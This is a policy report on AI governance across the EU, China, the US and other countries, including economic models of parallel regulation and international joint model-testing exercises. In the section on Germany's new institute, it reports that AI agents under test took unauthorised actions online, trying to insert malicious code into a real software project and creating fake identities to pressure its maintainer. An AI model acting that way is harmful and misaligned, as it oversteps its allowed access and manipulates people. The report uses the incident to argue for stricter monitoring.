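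The largest group of duties concerns high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Instead, the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The Spanish law firm Garrigues, in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, dates the Council's final vote to 29 June. The Parliament's timeline puts adoption a month earlier, but the regulation itself is dated 8 July.

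*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains the new schedule. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the availability of technical standards, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without new obligations as long as it does not change the design.

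The Omnibus also added a ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. On the same day, a duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply to systems already on the market before August.

Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, including the power to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. But Buza and Taha (2026) note in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that two months later the Commission was still consulting on the enforcement procedure, and Italy had only just designated its national authorities. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems also came out that October, and the others are still in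 development. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

The EU's date could be 2021, when it published a draft law; 2024, when it passed the law; 2026, when it began enforcing the law against model providers; or 2028, when all of it will be in operation.

### China: several narrow rules

China has no general AI statute. Its main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issues rules for one kind of service at a time, usually soon after that service becomes common. The first set, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. The second, issued on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, covered "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video) and required labels on content that might mislead people.

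The third set of rules was a response to chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July, which took effect in August. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, summarises the current Chinese rules. Providers must register a service with the authorities before launch if regulators think it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers also need legally obtained training data, and consent for any personal information in it. The rules ban pornography, false information and content that endangers national security, so they serve censorship as well as safety.

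China has kept adding rules. *AI Governance in 2025* (Patel) describes labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 with a mandatory national standard setting out the labels in detail. Newer safeguards for AI companions require breaks, reminders that the companion is not a person, and age checks. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) also lists the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, which is non-binding guidance.

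### The United States: a federal order and its reversal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It told companies to report to the government when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No other government yet had a duty in force that depended on the amount of computing used in training.

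The duty ended on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's new term, when he revoked the executive order, as a president can do at any time. Three days later, he signed another order directing officials to look for actions taken under the revoked order that hindered American AI leadership, and to suspend or undo them.

Takshashila's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) describes US states as becoming the main AI regulators that year, producing a patchwork of laws. Colorado had passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It later replaced this law with one that covers "automated decision-making technology" and avoids mentioning discrimination.

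California and New York passed narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes to the version the legislature had passed. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also describes bills on powerful models in Illinois, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Illinois and Michigan bills go beyond California's law by requiring outside auditors.

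The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without passing a broad national law. In December 2025 Trump signed an order threatening to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In a later policy framework, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and no new federal regulator. Congress has passed at least one narrow statute, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can also apply older laws to AI companies.

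The November 2026 midterms have not changed any of this yet. Democrats won both houses of Congress but do not take control until January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A national statute would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### South Korea, Japan and the missing British bill

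South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act has applied since January 2026. Many of its requirements resemble those in the EU's AI Act, including duties for "high-impact" systems, labels for generated content and safety measures for very large models. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea is therefore closer than the EU to having a working regulator for high-risk uses, but its enforcement has hardly been tested.

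Japan's act sets up a government AI headquarters, calls for a national plan and asks companies to cooperate, but contains no penalties. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The act could be grouped with the voluntary measures almost as easily as with the binding ones.

Britain has not passed a law based on either approach. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but no bill has followed. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

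Several other governments, including Singapore's, have deliberately avoided a general AI statute. Takshashila reports that India has relied on self-regulation and voluntary disclosure. Patel observes that few domestic laws modelled on the EU's had appeared by the end of 2025, although governments had been working on guidance and technical standards.

### Testing bodies and voluntary promises

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a British AI safety institute a few days earlier, and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, announced an American one in London as the summit opened. Both governments had been preparing publicly for months. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce formed that spring, and the American one was part of an existing standards agency.

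Japan followed with an institute in February 2024, Singapore designated one in May, and Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement supporting cooperation between such institutes. Germany signed it but did not decide to create its own institute until June 2026, about two and a half years after the British and American announcements.

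The American institute dates from the same week as the executive order but has outlasted it. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a few months after Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name. Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, and both work through agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to investigate.

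Companies began making formal promises at about the same time. Seven American firms accepted commitments at the White House in July 2023, including testing their models before release. The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers on 30 October 2023, the same day as Biden's order, and sixteen companies from several countries made further promises at Seoul. Buza and Yönt Gökcen record that 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026. These texts spread quickly because none needed a parliament's approval. They should not count as rules in a comparison with the nuclear statutes, which allowed prison sentences for violations.

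### What 1,756 developments amount to

Digital Policy Alert, an independent project that records changes in digital policy, gives a far larger figure. In November 2026 it counted 1,756 domestic AI developments since January 2020. Governments had adopted or put in force 759 of these and were still deliberating on 821. The remaining 176, about a tenth, presumably include proposals that failed and measures that governments withdrew.

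Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* covers courts and executives as well as legislatures, so the 1,756 figure is not a count of laws. The total also depends on whether one counts policy changes or the steps that advance them. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) describes a method that follows each change, or "intervention", through a life cycle and records the steps as "events". One view of the tracker shows 71 events that advance 43 interventions.

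A single bill can take up several entries. In their August 2026 roundup, Buza and Vaithyanathan link to four entries for a Belgian bill on influencer marketing: two on content moderation, one on consumer protection and one on advertising practices. That bill is not about AI, but if the project records AI bills in the same way, a broad bill will count for more than a narrow one simply because it covers more subjects.

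The entries differ even more in legal force than in breadth. The AI developments that the roundups list for August to October 2026 include Turkey's action plan, South Korea's ethics principles, an Italian decree on liability and an Australian bill for an AI "kill switch". An action plan may bind nobody outside the government, and some items under deliberation may stay there for years. The *Policy Tracker* of the DCO, an intergovernmental body for the digital economy, describes a Thai draft that combines risk-based duties with supervised trials and has no announced date for reaching the cabinet or parliament.

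Growth in the count over time is also hard to interpret. The project started in April 2021, according to the University of Zurich's *The Digital Policy Alert*, so its staff must have gathered the first fifteen months of entries afterwards, when minor drafts and consultations are easier to miss. The project had also added eight African countries by February 2025 and now follows more than 60 jurisdictions, so some of the increase will come from wider coverage.

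Even so, the total is good evidence that activity is widespread and that roughly half of it is unfinished. It provides little evidence of whether any regulator has enforced an adopted rule or any company has changed a product because of one.

### How simultaneous was it?

In May 2024 Digital Policy Alert described a "broad, simultaneous advance of AI rules" on the basis of eleven AI rulebooks. The phrase fits the amount of drafting under way at that moment. It fits the rules in force less well, because for most types of rule one jurisdiction was clearly ahead:

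- China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and required labels on synthetic content from January 2023. The EU's labelling duty followed in August 2026.
- China regulated generative AI in August 2023. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied two years later.
- The United States was first with a duty based on the computing used in training, in October 2023, and gave it up fifteen months later. The EU's extra duties for the largest models began in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026.
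- On a general AI statute, Colorado's governor signed in May 2024, four days before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. But the EU's proposal was by then three years old, and Colorado's act has gone.

The release of ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit each led several governments to act at about the same time. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, China drafted its generative AI measures, the White House gathered its commitments, the G7 started work on its code and Britain formed its taskforce. ChatGPT also raised the stakes in the EU's negotiations over general-purpose models, which had already begun. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, included provisions on general-purpose AI that negotiators had written before the launch. The Bletchley summit gave the British and American governments a deadline for announcing their institutes, and the follow-up summit in Seoul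 encouraged other governments to set up their own.

The statutes had less of a common trigger. Every binding measure in the table above came after the EU published its proposal in April 2021, including China's algorithm rules, which first appeared in draft four months later. South Korean legislators had access to the EU's text for more than three and a half years before they voted. The history therefore looks partly sequential, at least in that the EU published its text first. But other jurisdictions did not necessarily follow that text, and China's rules bear little resemblance to it.

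When Colorado and South Korea legislated on systems similar to those covered by the EU's high-risk duties, they had no European results to draw on because those duties still do not apply. China's generative AI measures, by contrast, had been in force for sixteen months when South Korea passed its act, and for over two years when California passed SB 53. By then, lawmakers abroad could have drawn on evidence from China about registering and labelling AI services.

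AI governance is also still spreading to more countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that national AI strategies are growing fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, and that emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024. Strategies are weaker than laws, but these governments can see what earlier adopters did.

AI laws do not seem to have appeared unusually close together compared with the nuclear laws of 1945 and 1946. Counting only acts of legislatures, six jurisdictions passed AI laws within about nineteen months, from Colorado to New York, which is close to the nuclear figure. With China's regulations included, the first six took nearly four years. Of the six countries that passed nuclear laws by the end of 1946, only France seems to be under a general AI statute now, and that statute is the EU's. The United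 States had a nuclear law a year after Hiroshima but has no comparable AI law four years after ChatGPT.

AI governance was faster than nuclear governance in one respect, the founding of testing bodies, but these bodies have far weaker powers than the nuclear commissions had. Some of the gaps below compare different kinds of things. The "first six" laws are the first six among those described here, as smaller countries have also passed AI laws.

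| Gap | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting event to first binding response | Hiroshima to the French ordinance: over 2 months | ChatGPT to China's generative AI measures: 7 months |
| First to sixth jurisdiction with a law | France to Britain: 13 months | China to California: 45 months; legislatures only, Colorado to New York: 19 months |
| Prompting event to the sixth law | 15 months | 34 months with China's rules counted; 37 months without |
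| First to second public body | Canada's board to the American commission's takeover: under 3 months | British and American institutes: under a week |
| First body to a late follower | | British institute to Germany's decision: 31 months |
| Passage of a law to its main duties | Canada: 6 weeks; United States: 5 months | California: 3 months; South Korea: 13 months; EU high-risk rules: 42 to 50 months |
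| One type of rule reaching the next large jurisdiction | Accident liability, United States to Britain and West Germany: 2 years | Generative or general-purpose models, China to the EU: 2 years; labels on synthetic content: 43 months |

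## Whether several regulators learn faster than one

Optimists about AI governance see each government as running an experiment from which the others can learn. Economists studied a similar problem around 1960, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing aircraft designs to pay for, and found that trying several at once saves time and can even save money. Trying several sets of rules at once should have the same benefits, but only under conditions that AI regulators have so far partly met.

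### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson published the best-known analysis of parallel R&D in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells his main example. The US Air Force wants a new fighter but cannot tell whether a design is good until it has built and flown a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a bad one needs $100 million and 50 months.

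Building two prototypes at the same time instead of one lowers the fighter's average cost from $90 million to $88 million and cuts the time it takes from 58 months to about 51, because the Air Force is less likely to have to finish a bad design. Further prototypes save more time but raise the cost.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, which is for the Air Force to build one prototype at a time and start another only if the last one turned out badly. With a limit of three prototypes, the average cost falls to about $80 million, the lowest of all these options, but the average time rises to almost 66 months. Parallel trials therefore mainly save time, and they are more useful when an early success is worth more.

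### Five regulators instead of one

We can apply the same reasoning to regulators with some invented numbers. Suppose that any new AI rule has a 30% chance of working, and that it takes three years to find out. If regulators try one rule at a time, they need 1/0.3, or about 3.3, tries on average, which takes ten years. If five regulators try five different rules at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. A single regulator would need 15 years to reach the same chance. If all five rules fail, the regulators try five more, so they wait 3/0.83, or 3.6, years on average and run about six trials.

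This assumes that the five rules differ in substance. If they are effectively the same rule, they will succeed or fail together, and five trials are no better than one. If there is a 50% chance that all five are identical, the chance of a success in the first three years falls from 83% to 57%.

| How regulators try rules | Chance of a success within three years | Average wait | Average number of trials |
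|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 30% | 10 years | 3.3 |
| One at a time, with each failure adding 10 percentage points to the next rule's chance | 30% | 7.3 years | 2.4 |
| Five different rules at once | 83% | 3.6 years | 6.0 |
| Five at once, identical half the time | 57% | 5.3 years | 8.8 |
| Five at once, always identical | 30% | 10 years | 16.7 |

The second row assumes that regulators learn from failures. Scherer found that this strengthens the case for going one at a time, since later regulators can avoid earlier ones' mistakes. In this example, learning makes the sequential order much cheaper, but still not faster than five different trials at once. Even if one failure taught regulators enough that the second try always worked, the average wait would be 5.1 years, because the first rule fails 70% of the time and its failure takes three years to show. Learning from failure could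 make the sequential order faster only if some of the five simultaneous trials also duplicated each other.

Regulators can also start with a few trials and run more at once if those fail. Scherer calculated the cheapest schedule for a research programme in which each project has only a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance overall. It starts with 6 projects and, if they fail, runs 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in later periods. In the regulators' case, starting with two rules and moving to five at a time if both fail would take 4.8 years and 4.9 trials on average. The history of AI law looks more like this staggered schedule than like five simultaneous trials. In 2023 China alone regulated generative AI, and several others followed with different rules.

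### Different rules, measured results and second thoughts

The benefit of having several regulators depends first on whether they try different approaches, which they may not do on their own. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The simple economics of research portfolios*, observe that many possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, so competing researchers draw on the same ideas. Regulators also read each other's drafts and consult many of the same experts. Some duplication is useful, since a rule may fail in one country because of bad enforcement and work in another. But *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, which models competing firms, suggests that rivals can easily duplicate too much of each other's work.

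Regulators also have to know whether a rule worked. In the example, they get a clear answer after three years. In practice, a government would have to say in advance what the rule should achieve, collect data on it, and publish the result even if it was embarrassing. The Air Force had an easier task, because people mostly agree on the result of a test flight.

Finally, governments have to be willing to change their rules. After the first round of five trials, an average of three and a half jurisdictions would have a rule that had failed, and they would benefit from the other trials only if they adopted a rule that had worked elsewhere. A government that never revises its rules has a 30% chance of a good one, however many others are experimenting.

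Trying several approaches in parallel is harder with statutes than with aircraft prototypes. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an early RAND version of his analysis, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects for the early stages of development, when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. A comprehensive law is closer to the finished system. The EU's AI Act will have taken seven years from proposal to full application. Guidance, supervised trials of new products and voluntary testing are better suited to parallel trials, since governments can drop them without a vote in parliament.

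The number of governments also does not determine the number of trials. During the Second World War, the United States alone initially backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Officials changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943, so picking one early would have been risky. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) makes a similar point about policy, noting that one central government can try different policies in different regions. Experiments were therefore possible under American leadership in nuclear governance, and having a dozen AI regulators does not guarantee that they will happen.

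### Letting somebody else run the experiment

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" for the rest of the country. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, raised the classic objection that there may be too few experiments. A politician who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails, while politicians elsewhere can copy it if it succeeds, so each has a reason to let somebody else go first.

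In the worked example, a regulator acting alone raises the chance of finding a working rule from zero to 30%. If one other regulator is already trying a different rule, a second try raises the chance from 30% to 51%, a gain of 21 points. If four others are already trying, a fifth raises it from 76% to 83%, a gain of only 7 points. The fifth regulator still has to do all the work of its own trial, so it may reasonably decide to wait if it can easily copy a rule that works elsewhere.

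Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, ask what governments will try as well as whether they will try anything. Their model has two districts with different preferences and three steps:

1. Each district picks a type of policy, which may be close to what its neighbour would like or far from it.
2. Each decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve the policy.
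3. Both see the results, and each keeps its own policy or switches to its neighbour's.

The two districts together usually do best when each picks a policy somewhat closer to its neighbour's taste, so that a success in one is useful in both. But unless their preferences are very different, each self-interested district picks a policy that its neighbour will find less attractive, even if that policy is somewhat worse for itself, so that the neighbour cannot simply wait and copy. If the districts are very similar, even this does not prevent copying, and only one of them experiments. The model therefore casts doubt on the value of variety as well as on the number of trials, because governments may choose different rules in order to make their results less useful to others.

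Callander and Harstad also describe a remedy, which they call a policy tournament. If the districts expect a central government to impose one policy on both of them later, each may experiment in order to have its own policy chosen. Harmonisation is wasteful in itself, since one district may have to give up a policy that worked, but the experiments it encourages can justify the waste. The published version of the paper (2015) keeps this sequence of deliberate divergence followed by gradual centralisation. There is no world government to choose one country's AI rules for all the others, although American states and EU members do have a central government above them.

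Other models are more favourable to having many regulators. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that free-riding can produce useful variety when there are many policies to choose from. A government learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's experiment, because it will see the neighbour's results anyway. Callander and Harstad cite a computer model by Kollman, Miller and Page (2000) in which decentralised parallel search does better than centralised search on moderately complex problems. AI regulation offers many policies to choose from, but it is unclear whether it counts as moderately complex.

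The six legislatures that passed AI laws between May 2024 and December 2025 did not wait for one another's results. They probably had stronger motives than producing information, such as protecting their residents or answering voters. Even the British government, which has no bill, is waiting for international principles rather than for other countries' results. The differences between Chinese and European rules can also be explained without strategic behaviour, since China's rules serve censorship as well. Free-riding may matter more for evaluation than for legislation, because a law can win votes as soon as it passes, while a careful study of whether it worked may mainly help other governments.

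### Copying without new evidence

The opposite danger is that governments follow each other but learn very little. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which it makes sense to copy those who acted earlier and ignore one's own information.

Suppose governments choose in turn between two rules, and each has private evidence that points to the better rule 70% of the time. The first government follows its evidence. If the second makes the same choice, the third can infer that two pieces of evidence favour that rule. It then makes the same choice even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces outweigh one. The fourth government can see that the third would have copied regardless, so it learns nothing from the third's choice and copies as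 well. A hundred governments may end up with the same rule based on only two pieces of evidence.

With these numbers, about 16% of cascades settle on the worse rule if each government follows its own evidence whenever the public record is balanced or nearly so. Adding governments to the end of the line does not reduce this figure. If the governments instead published and pooled their evidence, the chance of a mistake would shrink towards zero as their number grew.

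Parallel building offers some protection against cascades, because governments that choose before they can see each other's choices have to use their own evidence, so their choices contain more information. But AI lawmakers have been able to read the EU's proposal since April 2021, well before most of them voted. A modest amount of new public information can also reverse a cascade, because people know that the cascade rests on little evidence. A good published evaluation of a rule could do this, provided that governments can still change course easily.

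Nuclear power offers a well-known possible example of a cascade. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, the type the United States exported. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this technology became dominant even though people considered it inferior to others. The US Navy had adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. When a civilian market appeared, light water was therefore further along than its rivals, and it was entrenched by the time they were ready.

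Cowan attributes light water's dominance to increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes better or cheaper for the next user as more people use and develop it. The pattern resembles a cascade, since later buyers followed earlier ones towards a possibly inferior choice. But buyers in a pure cascade copy because they infer that earlier buyers knew something, whereas increasing returns give them good reason to follow even if they know the first choice was arbitrary. New information should also break a cascade, yet light water stayed dominant for decades despite the reputation of its rivals.

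Government money is another explanation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that the AEC accounted for about 20% of federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, around 40% of the AEC's research budget went to power reactors. The study also estimates that by 2005 the limits on accident liability had been worth at least as much to the industry as the AEC's total spending on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the value of this subsidy highly uncertain. Foreign buyers, who also got subsidised American fuel, were therefore responding to real advantages, even if policy had created some of them.

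It is also hard to know whether light water was inferior, because no rival design received comparable development. The case is therefore weak evidence that governments copy blindly. It better supports the worry that an early choice can gain advantages from being adopted first, before anyone has compared it fairly with the alternatives. Rules may have increasing returns too. Once companies have set up compliance departments and standards bodies have written technical standards around one law, a similar law elsewhere becomes cheaper to follow, whether or not the first one worked.

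### Three joint tests of AI models

The best-documented attempt by AI bodies to learn from one another comes from a network of testing institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three joint exercises, each of which mainly examined testing methods.

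| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading countries | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore and United Kingdom, each for one part |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Several unnamed models, some open and some closed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general questions in 14 languages | Safety prompts in ten languages; hacking tasks | Agents handling sensitive information, fraud and hacking tasks; nine languages in the first two |
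| What affected the results | Software settings and instructions | Whether a human or a machine graded the answers | The grader, the model's settings and faults in the test environment |

The first exercise showed that two regulators can easily get different results from the same system. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American and Singaporean teams gave Meta's Llama model the same school mathematics questions and worked examples. The Americans measured 96.4% accuracy and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2% and Britain's was 94.8%.

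The gap in reading comprehension scores was larger and had a different cause. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. Both approaches are valid, since careful instructions show what a model can do at its best and basic ones may be closer to ordinary use. But if a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

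The mathematics result supports having several regulators, but for a different reason than Nelson's model. Singapore found its mistake because others had run the same test. Regulators can check each other this way only if they do the same thing, but they need to try different things to find better rules. A network that standardises its tests will be better at catching errors, but may be less likely to discover that all its members are testing the wrong thing.

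The second exercise covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes testing models on 6,000 newly translated prompts and using a language model to grade their answers. The tested models scored about equally well in most languages, but human reviewers who spoke the languages often disagreed with the grades, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The human grading was also limited, because reviewers found room for interpretation even within one language and despite detailed instructions, and some languages had few reviewers.

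No single institute could easily have discovered this, since few have staff who read both Telugu and Korean. The exercise is also a small but clear example of learning from results. In November the three teams lost time reconciling their different methods, so for the hacking tasks in February, members agreed on instructions and used the same software from the start, which made the results quicker to review.

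The third exercise tested agents, systems that use tools and take several steps to complete a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, was not among them. Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. In its best language, one model behaved safely about 57% of the time and the other about 35%, while the top rate in the earlier conversational tests was about 99%. The models and topics were different, so this is only a hint that agents are harder to make safe. The two models that acted as graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

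In the hacking part, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same tasks and then varied the settings. More random output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. By dividing these variations among themselves, the three teams came close to Nelson's idea of parallel trials, although they were looking for better tests rather than better rules.

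### Shared guidance after twenty months

The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and listed its members' points of agreement and open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement that evaluators should state their objectives, make their work repeatable, report uncertainty and consider different languages. Members had not settled what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the papers that three institutes then wrote on these questions, with Singapore covering complete products, Canada covering what to publish and France covering priorities. This division of labour is sensible because it avoids having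 ten institutes write the same paper.

The network's first best-practice document came out in July 2026, twenty months after its first joint test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice to outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. Several recommendations correspond closely to the problems in the joint tests:

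- Evaluators should record the model version, settings and instructions, and keep full logs.
- They should check a sample of automatic grades against human judgement.
- They should adjust their instructions on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only from a separate set.
- They should start with small trial runs and read the transcripts for faults.

The document leaves out most of the harder problems, including how to interpret results, test agents, try to break safeguards, and study whether a model helps people do harm. Its advice applies to many tests of agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for the details. The network had made agents the subject of its third exercise a year before the document appeared. The members plan to cover agents next. So the institutes learned together, but more slowly than the technology changed.

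The United States may also have shaped the guidance more than its ten-member origin suggests. The guidance builds on a draft by NIST, the American standards agency that houses the American institute. After San Diego, NIST (2026) stated that the emerging consensus reflected many of its institute's own efforts, and that the institute would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. NIST has reason to emphasise its own influence, but to the extent that it is right, the guidance is partly a case of one country going first and others following, even though the network's members appear to work in parallel.

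Members are also making arrangements in pairs. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces that Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to regular exchanges about evaluation methods and new risks. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They will send some reports through existing intelligence-sharing channels, which may let them share findings they could not publish. Governments outside those channels will learn less from these reports.

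### Advice for a latecomer

Germany decided to create an AI security institute only in June 2026, so it is in the best position to learn from others' failures. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) draws lessons for the institute's planners from British and American experience.

One example comes from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the open internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. It discovered and published the incident itself. Wählisch advises Germany to control outside access strictly, monitor tests continuously and have serious incidents reviewed independently. This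 is the situation in the second row of the table of trials, where one body's failure improves the next one's chances. Learning from the failure depended on the British institute's willingness to publish an embarrassing mistake.

The British institute has no power to compel companies, so Wählisch also wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can act when researchers find a serious threat, and when to inform the public. He takes the American institute's change of name and mission in 2025 as a sign that a new institute needs stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

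These lessons are reasonable, but they come from a commentator's reading of events, not from a comparison of institutes with and without such powers. Germany has not yet settled the questions they address, and some of its disagreements are about the institute's aims rather than about evidence. The industry association Bitkom wants the institute to concentrate on threats from the most advanced models, while researchers at a German AI centre want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment and public services. Germany can use experience abroad to pursue either aim, but not to choose between them.

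### Three years of results

The joint exercises measured how models behave and how reliably institutes can test them. Regulators need to know both before they can judge a rule, but none of the exercises evaluated a law. Finding out whether a rule works would require comparing companies or users before and after it takes effect, or under different governments' rules, and excluding other causes.

The laws have had little time to produce such evidence. If three years is a fair period for judging a rule, as in the worked example, then among the main binding AI measures only China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI have been in force long enough. The rules now in force in the EU, South Korea and California have all applied for less than two years.

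Many other governments would have little use for results from the parts of China's rules that serve censorship. Governments have also been willing to change their rules without waiting for results. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems before any of them had applied, so no one learned from the original schedule whether those requirements work.

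## How AI rules and institutional models are copied between countries

Countries have mostly copied AI rules from each other before anyone could tell whether the rules worked. They have copied vocabulary, document formats and testing software most easily, and rules that forbid a company to do something much less. When American states turned frontier developers' practice of publishing safety frameworks into law, they left out the duty to stop.

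### How EU rules spread abroad

Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argued that the EU can export its rules without working through international institutions or seeking other governments' cooperation. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for any jurisdiction to have this kind of power:

- It has a large consumer market that global companies can't afford to leave.
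- It has institutions capable of writing and enforcing rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can go elsewhere.
- Companies would rather follow one standard everywhere than make a different version for each market.

Bradford says the last condition explains most of the Brussels effect. Separate versions may be technically difficult to make, cost more than one large production run, or harm a global brand. The effect is *de facto* when a company therefore applies EU rules worldwide, and *de jure* when a foreign government adopts EU-style rules. The *de facto* effect can lead to the *de jure* one, because companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for the same rules at home so that local rivals bear the same costs.

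A company that follows EU rules only in Europe is just obeying the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the choice it faces elsewhere. The company sells its EU version abroad if

R<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>1</sub> > R<sub>2</sub> − V<sub>2</sub> − F − D

where R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the revenues outside the EU from the EU version and from a separate one, V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> are the running costs of compliance, F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the separate version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products.

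Suppose, with invented figures, that a separate hiring tool would earn $50 million abroad but need a second development team costing $4 million. The EU version would earn $49 million there and cost $1 million to keep compliant. The company would keep $48 million with the EU version and $46 million with the separate one, so it sells the EU version everywhere. By contrast, removing a notice that tells users they are talking to a chatbot costs almost nothing, so the company will remove it in other countries if customers dislike it.

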